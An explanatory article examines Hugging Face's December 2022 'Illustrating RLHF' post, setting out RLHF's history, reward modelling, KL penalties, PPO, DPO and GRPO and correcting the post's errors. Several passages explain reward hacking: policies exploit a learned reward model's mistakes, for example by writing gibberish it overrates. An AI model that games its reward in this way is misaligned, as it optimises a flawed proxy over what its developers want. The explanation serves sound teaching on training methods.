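# Hugging Face's "Illustrating RLHF" and public understanding of reinforcement learning from human feedback

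## What is "Illustrating RLHF", and why was it written in December 2022?

Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains RLHF, a method of training a language model to produce outputs that score well on a measure learned from human judgements. Nathan Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla published it on 9 December 2022 on the blog of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models, datasets and code. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot it said it had trained with RLHF. Few people outside the large laboratories had worked on the method, and the post was an attempt to explain it to everyone else.

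### The basic vocabulary

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, as Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts it, the model predicts the next one, and repeating this produces a completion one step at a time. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, chose each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. The probability of a whole passage is a product of such predictions:

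p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

A model learns these probabilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Developers run it over a large body of text and compute a loss at each position, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss. Any further training of a pretrained model is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, often written by people, using the same next-token loss.

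In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward, rather than giving it examples to imitate. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. For text, the policy is the language model itself, the observation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and each new token is an action. The reward is a number r(x, y) that scores the finished text y as an answer to the prompt x, and somebody has to be able to supply it. Training aims to maximise the average of r over many prompts and many of the model's own answers, which makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

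### A number for "good" text

The post begins with the difficulty of finding such a number. A story should be creative, an informative passage true and a piece of code executable, and Lambert and his co-authors thought that writing a loss function for these qualities "seems intractable". The next-token loss doesn't measure them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this loss makes no distinction between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. The loss also pushes a model to imitate the bad examples in its training data along with the good ones.

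Researchers had long used automatic metrics to make up for this, and the post names two of them, BLEU and ROUGE. *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, introduced the first in 2002 as an inexpensive substitute for human judges of machine translation. The metric measures how close a translation comes to one or more professional translations. It counts how many of the candidate's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference translation. Each word or sequence is counted no more times than it occurs in any one reference, so a candidate consisting of "the" seven times scores 2/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat", rather than 7/7. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four match rates and applies a penalty if the output is too short.

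BLEU does not measure meaning. Papineni and colleagues observed that a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They accepted this because BLEU only had to match human judgement on average over a test corpus, where every system is subject to the same chance differences in wording. That defence is much weaker when the score is used as a reward, because a reward has to distinguish good from bad in individual texts.

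ROUGE does a similar job for summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues tested it directly. It agreed with human labellers about 57% of the time when comparing summaries from ordinary supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their better model trained on human feedback. When they selected summaries for a high ROUGE score, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, than when they selected with a model of human preferences. So the post's complaint that these metrics only compare a text with references "with simple rules" was well founded. The alternative it described was to use people's judgements as the measure of quality and optimise the model against that measure.

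### From Atari games to ChatGPT

The idea predates 2022. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily demonstrate or put into a formula. They showed people pairs of clips, a second or two long, of Atari games and simulated robots, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers while the agent trained against it. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour. OpenAI brought the method to language models two years later, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For matters of style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Summarisation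 went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying and suspected that labellers were using copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers more closely and monitored how far they agreed with the researchers. People then preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

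Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended RLHF from one task to instructions of nearly any kind. They argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the outputs of models. It used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how much people would like it, and then tuned the language model to raise that score with a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Labellers preferred the outputs of the smallest resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT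 models made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%, though two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to "human values" in any broader sense. Lambert and his co-authors were less careful, and wrote of aligning models to "complex human values".

Research on RLHF was read mainly by specialists until 30 November 2022, when OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT. OpenAI described the chatbot as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but with slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data for supervised fine-tuning. Trainers then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI trained reward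 models on the rankings and used them to fine-tune the chatbot with PPO, repeating the process several times. It credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

The whole account of the method was two paragraphs and a diagram. It mentioned reward models and PPO but barely explained them, and included no equations. Readers who wanted more detail had to turn to the research papers.

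### Who wrote the post, and how

Lambert seemed an unlikely person to fill that gap because he knew reinforcement learning but was new to its use on language models. He had worked on robotics and model-based reinforcement learning for his doctorate at Berkeley, according to the hosts of the podcast Latent Space. He had joined Hugging Face only in May 2022, according to the foreword to his later book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Manning).

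Castricato was not. The best account of how the two worked together is Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, a 2024 conversation for Lambert's newsletter and podcast. Lambert said there that Castricato had provided most of the information for the post. He also recalled asking Castricato, who was busy training big models at the time, "how does RLHF work? I need to write this blog post."

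Castricato's knowledge came from building the software. In 2021 he experimented with PPO on language models, for research on having models critique and revise text, and found no usable tools. The one candidate was Transformer Reinforcement Learning (TRL), a library by von Werra, which Castricato remembered in the interview as "an abandoned library that was very buggy" (adding that he meant no disrespect to von Werra). He and Havrilla made their own copy of the code, a fork, to add support for DeepSpeed, a program that spreads training over many processors, and meant to merge the change back into TRL. But they came to think that a tool companies and laboratories would use needed a full rewrite, and they designed it around the computing cluster of EleutherAI, an open research group. The rewrite became trlX, and the group around it became CarperAI, which soon joined the company Stability AI.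 There seems to have been no ill feeling over the fork. By December 2022 von Werra, Castricato and Havrilla were co-authors, and in *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) thank von Werra for the library that "initially inspired" theirs.

ChatGPT changed the audience for this work almost overnight. Castricato told Interconnects that the number of stars on trlX's GitHub page, a rough count of the people who have bookmarked the project, "exploded", though he gave no figure. By March 2025 it had reached 4,592, according to Ecosyste.ms. He had built trlX for companies with perhaps a thousand processors and an engineering team, but the first wave of interest came from bloggers. CarperAI was training models of around 40 billion parameters, while newcomers asked for help with models a hundredth of that size.

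That mismatch largely explains the post's timing and form. Most of the newcomers needed an explanation more than a library. Three of the four authors had already built the tools and could provide that explanation, and the fourth had recently had to ask the beginner's questions himself.

### What the post contains

After describing the problem of defining "good" text, Lambert and his co-authors say they asked ChatGPT to explain RLHF and it did "surprisingly well" but left gaps, which they proposed to fill. The post then explains RLHF in three steps, with diagrams: pretraining a language model, gathering data and training a reward model, and fine-tuning the language model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's papers number the steps differently. Ouyang and colleagues start with a pretrained model and make supervised fine-tuning the first step, whereas the post treats it as an optional part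 of pretraining. The rest of the post surveys open-source code, discusses limitations and open questions, and gives a long reading list that goes back to 2008 work on agents that learn from human scores.

The section on code gives a good picture of how little a newcomer could use in 2022. OpenAI had released the first code for RLHF on language models in 2019, alongside the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, but that public version worked only with a small GPT-2 of 124 million parameters. The post recommends three successors:

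- TRL, for fine-tuning models from the Hugging Face collection with PPO.
- trlX, for larger models. The post rates it as "production-ready" at scales such as 33 billion parameters and promises support for up to 200 billion. Besides PPO it offered Implicit Language Q-Learning, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of data instead of from freshly generated text.
- RL4LMs, a set of building blocks with four reinforcement learning algorithms and a choice of reward functions and metrics, which its developers had tested in up to 2,000 experiments.

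The post's authors had built two of the three libraries it described, so its assessment was not independent. Its description of trlX in particular seems optimistic compared with what Castricato said later. Havrilla and colleagues later reported that trlX supported models of 70 billion parameters and more, but Castricato recalled in an interview that PPO at 70 to 100 billion parameters took about 100 processors and an "insane" number of tricks. The team never found a very effective way to copy the constantly changing weights from the training program to the separate program that generated the model's text. As of March 2025, the last change to trlX's code recorded by Ecosyste.ms was from January 2024.

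On 13 December 2022, four days after the post was published, Hugging Face hosted Lambert's online lecture "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: From Zero to ChatGPT", which expanded on the post. The syllabus on Class Central's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* page starts with the history of reinforcement learning, covers the same three steps, compares ChatGPT with Anthropic's work, and ends with audience questions. In Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024*, Lambert called the lecture "my first big lecture on RLHF" and said he included it for posterity. The post has changed since December 2022. Its reading list now includes Meta's Llama 2, a model from 2023, and its closing lines thank several readers for corrections, one of them to the mathematics.

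## How does the post say RLHF works, and is its account correct?

The three-step outline in the Hugging Face post is correct. OpenAI followed the same steps for InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used them to train a chat assistant. Judged against the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers, the post gets some details wrong, mostly about how comparisons become a score and what happens in the reinforcement learning stage.

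### Step 1: pretraining, and whether to fine-tune first

The post treats supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's first step, as optional. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on labellers' answers to about 13,000 prompts, going through the data 16 times. The model was overfitting after one pass, as its next-token loss on answers it had not seen stopped improving. But further passes raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the researchers picked the final version by reward score.

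Anthropic's paper supports the post, though. Bai and colleagues did no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written answers. They used context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with a long prompt of example conversations. They considered this "much more like simple prompting". So SFT is optional in the sense that RLHF can work without it. But the post also says to start with a model that "responds well to diverse instructions", and a raw pretrained model usually doesn't. Lambert has since moved towards OpenAI's numbering. The three steps in his later book start with a model that can already follow users' questions, and in *Lecture 1* of his 2026 course he calls SFT "still needed as a foundation for maximum performance". It is more useful for a newcomer to think of SFT as the normal first stage after pretraining.

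The post also makes a minor error about model size when it says OpenAI used "a smaller version of GPT-3" for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and the largest was the same size as GPT-3. The post gives the 175 billion figure correctly a few paragraphs later.

### Step 2: turning comparisons into a score

The post explains well why reward models are trained on comparisons between answers rather than on scores. One person might give a 5 out of 7 to an answer that another would give a 6, so scores from different people are noisy and don't share a scale. Asking which of two answers is better avoids the problem of personal scales, but people still disagree. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues let people record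 how strongly they preferred an answer, then dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

The post is least clear about the next step. It says that head-to-head matchups can feed an Elo system, the rating method used in chess, to rank "the models and outputs", and that the rankings are then "normalized into a scalar reward signal for training". A reader would reasonably infer that every text gets a rating and that the reward model learns to reproduce the ratings. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did this. Their reward models score both answers in a pair, and no text has a target score because training uses only the difference between the two scores.

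The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of getting probabilities from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score r_preferred and the other r_rejected, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(r_preferred) / [exp(r_preferred) + exp(r_rejected)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_preferred) gives

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected))] = σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

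where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2, and a labeller prefers the first. The difference is 1.0, so the model's predicted probability of that choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other, and the adjustment is smaller when the model already gives the labeller's choice a high probability. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted all the scores before reinforcement learning so that the labellers' own answers had an average score of zero.

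The loss must take the logarithm of each comparison's probability before averaging over comparisons. Lambert got this wrong in his 2026 course, as he acknowledged in *Q&A 2* after a reader noticed that his derivation maximised the probability of each comparison separately and then jumped to the loss. A model that assigns 90% and 50% to two human choices has the same average probability as one that assigns 70% to both, but its average loss is higher (0.40 against 0.36). Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the loss, favours the second model.

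Elo is related to reward modeling, which may be how it got into the post. Both use the same curve to turn score differences into win probabilities, but in different units. Bai and colleagues give a conversion of about 174 Elo points for each point of reward-model score, and a player who leads by 174 points should win 73% of games. They used Elo to compare whole models by how often crowdworkers preferred each model's replies, and kept these scores separate from the preference model's scores to avoid confusing the two.

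For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem and saved computation. The reward model was the fine-tuned language model with its last layer, which produces token probabilities, replaced by one that outputs a single number. It predicted the choices of the labellers whose rankings it was trained on 72% of the time, and those of a new group 70% of the time, which is about as well as one labeller predicted another's choices.

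The post's authors suggest that a reward model probably needs a similar capacity to the model it judges. OpenAI's practice was a poor fit for this idea even then, because a 6-billion-parameter reward model served a 175-billion-parameter policy. OpenAI chose the small one to save computation and because training at 175 billion could be unstable. Anthropic's experiments are kinder to the suggestion. Policies that trained against small preference models eventually did badly when the 52-billion-parameter one judged them. (The post puts the range of Anthropic's reward models at 10 to 52 billion parameters. They started at 13 million.)

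### Step 3: the reward and the KL penalty

After covering the reward model, the post sets up the reinforcement learning problem and emphasises how many token sequences the policy might receive (about 10⁴⁷⁰ for inputs of 100 tokens). This is right, but it makes the task sound more like a long game than it is. In the simpler setup that Ouyang and colleagues describe, the policy answers a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

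The reward is not just the reward model's score. The post gives it as

r = r_θ − λ · KL

where r_θ is the score, KL measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model, and λ sets how much that movement costs. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a prompt x, it is the average, over answers y that the policy writes, of

log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives the answer, minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it. In training, the difference for the answer at hand stands in for the average.

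The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training text, and reinforcement learning will find strange strings that the model overrates. For example, with λ = 0.1, the reward model might mistakenly score a piece of gibberish at 3.0, compared with the answer that scored 1.2. These numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| | Score r_θ | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Difference | Penalty | Reward |
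|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible answer | 1.2 | −2.2 | −3.7 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Gibberish | 3.0 | −2 | −42 | 40 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

The policy has become about 4.5 times as likely as the reference model to write the sensible answer, and the penalty for this is very small. It has also learned to write gibberish that the reference model would almost never produce, and the penalty for that cancels the whole gain.

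How well this works depends on λ. Lambert's later book derives the policy that would exactly maximise this reward. That policy multiplies each text's probability under the reference model by exp(r_θ/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method that doesn't use a separate reward model, starts from the same formula. In the example, the policy would write the sensible answer about 650 million times as often as the gibberish. If λ fell below about 0.047, it would write the gibberish more often.

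Anthropic set λ, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.001. Bai and colleagues reported that the KL was typically below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1, and they suspected that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The post is therefore right that Anthropic used the penalty, but it overstates how much the penalty mattered there. The post also warns that a policy can start producing gibberish without the penalty. That is a fair warning, though whether it happens depends on how easy the reward model is to fool and how long training continues.

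The post also describes the penalty as keeping the policy close to "the initial pretrained model". For InstructGPT, the reference was the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty protected what the model had learned from the labellers' answers as well as from pretraining.

### One text, two probabilities

Both log-probabilities in each row of the table are for the same text. The policy writes an answer, and the reference model computes the probability it assigns to that answer, without writing one of its own.

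In a technical note, the post's authors warn that the diagram above it "makes it look like both models generate different responses", and they explain the correct procedure. In the closing lines, they thank Igor Kotenkov for pointing out a technical error in the KL term, the diagram and the description, and Robert Kirk for correcting factual errors about particular implementations of RLHF. They don't give the original wording or the dates of the changes.

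The misreading has persisted despite the warning. *大模型入门(六)—— RLHF微调大模型*, a Chinese tutorial whose title means roughly "Introduction to large models (6): fine-tuning large models with RLHF", cites the post as its reference. It describes the diagram as showing two texts, y₁ from the initial model and y₂ from the fine-tuned one, with the KL divergence keeping the two models' results close. The mistake is easy to make because people do compare two outputs in step two.

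A sentence still in the post in July 2026 encourages the same mistake. It says the KL divergence is "approximated via sampling from both distributions" and refers to a note by John Schulman, who led the development of PPO. But in that note, *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), Schulman draws samples from only one distribution and computes their probabilities under both. Bai and colleagues likewise measured the divergence on the policy's own samples. In *Lecture 10* of the 2026 course, Lambert now correctly describes it as "sampling from the policy and scoring against the reference".

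A log-probability of −42 means that the reference model would write the gibberish about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The problem therefore shows up immediately in samples from the policy, but in practice would never show up in samples from the reference model.

Schulman was actually writing about how to make the estimate less noisy. The plain difference of log-probabilities is right on average but can be negative for a single text, even though the true divergence never is. If the policy gives an answer a log-probability of −3 and the reference gives it −2, the difference is −1 and the penalty becomes a small bonus. Schulman's alternative is (ρ − 1) − log ρ, where ρ is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. It gives 0.72 for the same answer, is never negative, and has the same average. In a test with two very similar distributions, the plain estimate's standard deviation was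 20 times the true value, while the alternative's was 1.4 times.

Specialists also make mistakes with this term. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies open-source projects and papers that computed a reasonable KL estimate and then differentiated it directly as a loss, which generally does not give the gradient of the KL divergence. The post's statement is still wrong, and the technical note a few paragraphs below contradicts it.

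### PPO and the missing value model

Once an answer has its reward, PPO has to decide how to change the policy. A reward of 1.05 isn't enough to go on. It might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO therefore uses a further network, the value model, which reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the reward to expect. The gap between the actual and the predicted reward is called the advantage. If the value model expected 0.8, the sensible answer has an advantage of +0.25 and its tokens become more probable. The gibberish has −1.8 and its tokens become less probable. (This treats the answer as a single action. In practice the value model makes a prediction at every token, which helps PPO work out which parts of an answer deserve the credit.)

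The post's most serious omission is that it never mentions the value model. It presents the reward function as the point where all the models come together, so a reader would count only three: the policy, the reference model and the reward model. PPO also needs value predictions. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model, so training the largest InstructGPT involved two networks of 175 billion parameters and two of 6 billion. Daniel Plop describes an arrangement that takes less compute, in which the value model is just an extra output attached to the policy. Readers who haven't been told what a value model is can easily confuse value with reward. The Chinese tutorial makes this mistake when it defines the "value function" as the reward model combined with the constraint on the policy, which is the post's definition of the reward function.

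On PPO itself the post is brief but roughly right. It describes an algorithm that limits each update so that training stays stable, and leaves the details to other guides. The limit works through the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" forces the ratio into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. PPO gains nothing by raising it past 0.12 in that round of updates, so the push stops there. For a negative advantage, the push stops at 0.08.

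Clipping is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, and the post blurs them a little by describing the penalty as discouraging large moves "with each training batch". Clipping limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty is based on the policy's total distance from the reference model, regardless of how slowly it moved.

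### InstructGPT's extra term, and repeating the loop

The other slip still in the July 2026 copy concerns an addition that OpenAI made to the objective. Reinforcement learning had made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing in ordinary next-token training, so that the full objective became

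average of [r_θ(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(x) over pretraining text

Here β plays the role of λ, and γ sets the weight of the added term. The post describes this term as using "pre-training gradients (from the human annotation set)", which is a contradiction, because the text came from the pretraining data and not from labellers. Lambert's book gives the correct source. The post also wrongly introduces the term as an addition to the reward function. A reward scores the policy's answers, whereas this term is computed on existing documents. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means the models trained with this term unless stated otherwise, so it was not a side experiment.

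Finally, the post explains that the reward model and the policy can keep improving in turns, as people compare the newer policy's answers. It says this would work only for dialogue agents with "an engaged user base", but Bai and colleagues had already done it with hired crowdworkers. For about five weeks, they gave the workers new models roughly weekly, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new policy on the combined data. To check that the benefit didn't come simply from having more data, they trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's data came entirely from the original model, while the second's was an even mixture that included answers from the newer models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

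## Which of the post's open questions have been answered since 2022?

The Hugging Face post left at least six questions about RLHF open. Three were about engineering: which algorithm to use, whether training could learn from existing text instead of generating new text, and how many parameters to train. The others were how large the reward model should be, how to get good human data, and how to stop models from stating falsehoods without any sign of doubt. The engineering questions have seen the most progress, while the ones that depend on human judgement are still largely open.

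Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) help explain the difference in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if solving it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They class the difficulty of optimising a policy as tractable and people's inability to judge very hard tasks as fundamental, though they admit that the boundary is not sharp.

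### Is PPO the right algorithm?

According to the post, PPO was relatively old and there was no structural reason other algorithms couldn't improve on it. Two later algorithms did so by removing one of the models PPO needs.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and solved it for the reward:

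r(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

Z(x), the constant that makes the policy's probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every possible answer and therefore impractical to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it cancels. The result is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

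loss = −log σ(λ log [π(y_preferred | x) / π_ref(y_preferred | x)] − λ log [π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)])

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If λ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1.5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 0.5, the difference is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. Developers can minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without generating any text. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it did at least as well as PPO.

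Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), including Lambert, made a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2, with both algorithms on each of five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO did better on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. With DPO alone, the best of the five datasets beat the worst by 6.3 points.

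A small team could reasonably decide that 0.7 points weren't worth the effort. Castricato told Interconnects that making PPO work well meant launching perhaps 300 training runs and stopping 99% of them, usually within the first few steps. DPO needs about as much computing power as ordinary fine-tuning, which people do on consumer graphics cards.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the reinforcement learning but removes the value model. Instead of predicting the reward to expect, it generates a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the group's average:

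advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one answer out of four earns 1 and the rest earn −1, the mean is −0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the good answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. According to Lambert's book, GRPO keeps two copies of the language model in memory (the policy and the reference) where PPO needs three, although GRPO usually needs many more answers per prompt.

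### Rewards from a checker

GRPO is closely associated with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, so no reward model is needed to predict human preferences. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, departs furthest from the post's recipe because it drops both the learned reward model and the KL penalty. The reward is 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct and −1 if it isn't. The researchers rejected a learned reward model because policies tend to exploit its mistakes, and the KL penalty because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. To make the checking reliable, they rewrote problems to have whole-number answers. For example, if the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new version asked for a + b + c.

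The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30% and DAPO reached 50%. The largest gain, eight points, came from filtering out problems where the answers in a group were all right or all wrong. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so it contributes nothing to training.

Another of their changes addressed exploration, which the post had listed as undocumented. Under PPO's usual clipping limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Unlikely tokens therefore had little chance to become likely, and some groups of answers became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 kept the answers more varied and added two points.

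All this works because a program can check a maths answer. No such program exists for creative stories, the post's first example. Casper and colleagues class the exploitation of an imperfect reward model as a fundamental problem, meaning one that can be overcome only by a method that is no longer RLHF, and DAPO avoids the problem with such a method.

PPO is no longer central to TRL, the library that the post recommended for it. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), published on 31 March, lists the methods with stable support as SFT, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation page marks PPO as experimental. Promotion to the stable group depends on how many people use a method and how much work it takes to maintain, so the label is not a judgement on quality. PPO can still improve a model. In a summarisation test described in Hugging Face's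 *PPO Trainer*, an AI judge preferred the output of a 1-billion-parameter PPO model 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the SFT model it started from.

Other algorithms offer real benefits, which answers the post's question. The choice among them depends mainly on the budget and on whether a program can check the model's answers.

### Did offline learning win?

In PPO, the reward model has to score every text that the policy generates, which takes a lot of compute if the reward model is large. The post suggested avoiding this with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of texts, and singled out Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL). ILQL adds an extra output to the language model that estimates Q-values, meaning the total reward to expect after choosing a token. It then uses these estimates to adjust the model's token probabilities.

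Offline learning did become popular, but through DPO rather than ILQL. Castricato told Interconnects in 2024 that this was "just a timing thing" and that everyone would have used ILQL instead if it had come out a week after ChatGPT.

The dates don't support this explanation very well. The ILQL paper came out in June 2022, and trlX already included the method when ChatGPT brought its rush of newcomers. The post recommended ILQL nine days after ChatGPT's launch. DPO didn't arrive until May 2023, and Lambert recalled in the same conversation that it took off some months later, after Hugging Face used it to train a popular model called Zephyr. Castricato acknowledged that DPO was "very, very simple", while ILQL was less so and had some stability problems. Simplicity and a good public example seem to explain DPO's popularity better than timing does, but they are not evidence that it produces better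 models than ILQL would have.

Offline learning has not become standard everywhere. GRPO and DAPO generate new answers throughout training, and the comparison by Ivison and colleagues slightly favours PPO, which does the same. RLVR also weakens the post's argument about computation, because checking a whole number takes almost none, although generating the answers still does. The question is only partly answered, since offline methods are the easy option for learning from preferences, but training for reasoning has moved towards online methods.

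### How many parameters need training?

The post explained that developers often froze some of a model's parameters because training all of them was too expensive at 10 billion or more. It called the right number to freeze an open research problem, and pointed readers to Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction, so that the model uses

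W + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 correction to it has 8,192.

In 2025, Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab studied when LoRA is good enough. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing their results, reports that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. Full fine-tuning needs three large multiplications for each weight matrix: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to calculate the change to the matrix. LoRA avoids nearly all of the third, which accounts for the saving.

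For reinforcement learning, Schulman and colleagues found that even a rank-1 correction could match full training. They argued that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, so 100,000 answers provide at most 100,000 bits, which a small correction can hold. Supervised fine-tuning provides a signal at every token, so it can need a larger correction.

The question therefore has a good answer for RLVR. The same reasoning should hold for RLHF, where the reward model also gives one number per answer, but this is only an inference from the argument. Either way, LoRA has become common, and eight of the nine training libraries that Hugging Face compared in March 2026 support it.

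### How should the reward model relate to the policy?

"Illustrating RLHF" suggested that a reward model probably needs about the same capacity as the model it judges. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model against each of two reward models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, both built from the same preference data. The larger reward model raised accuracy on school-level maths problems from 53% to 58%, but it raised the average across all the benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8.

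Judging a reward model before using it is difficult too. RewardBench, a test that Lambert helped create, measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. In the same experiments, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) likewise reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

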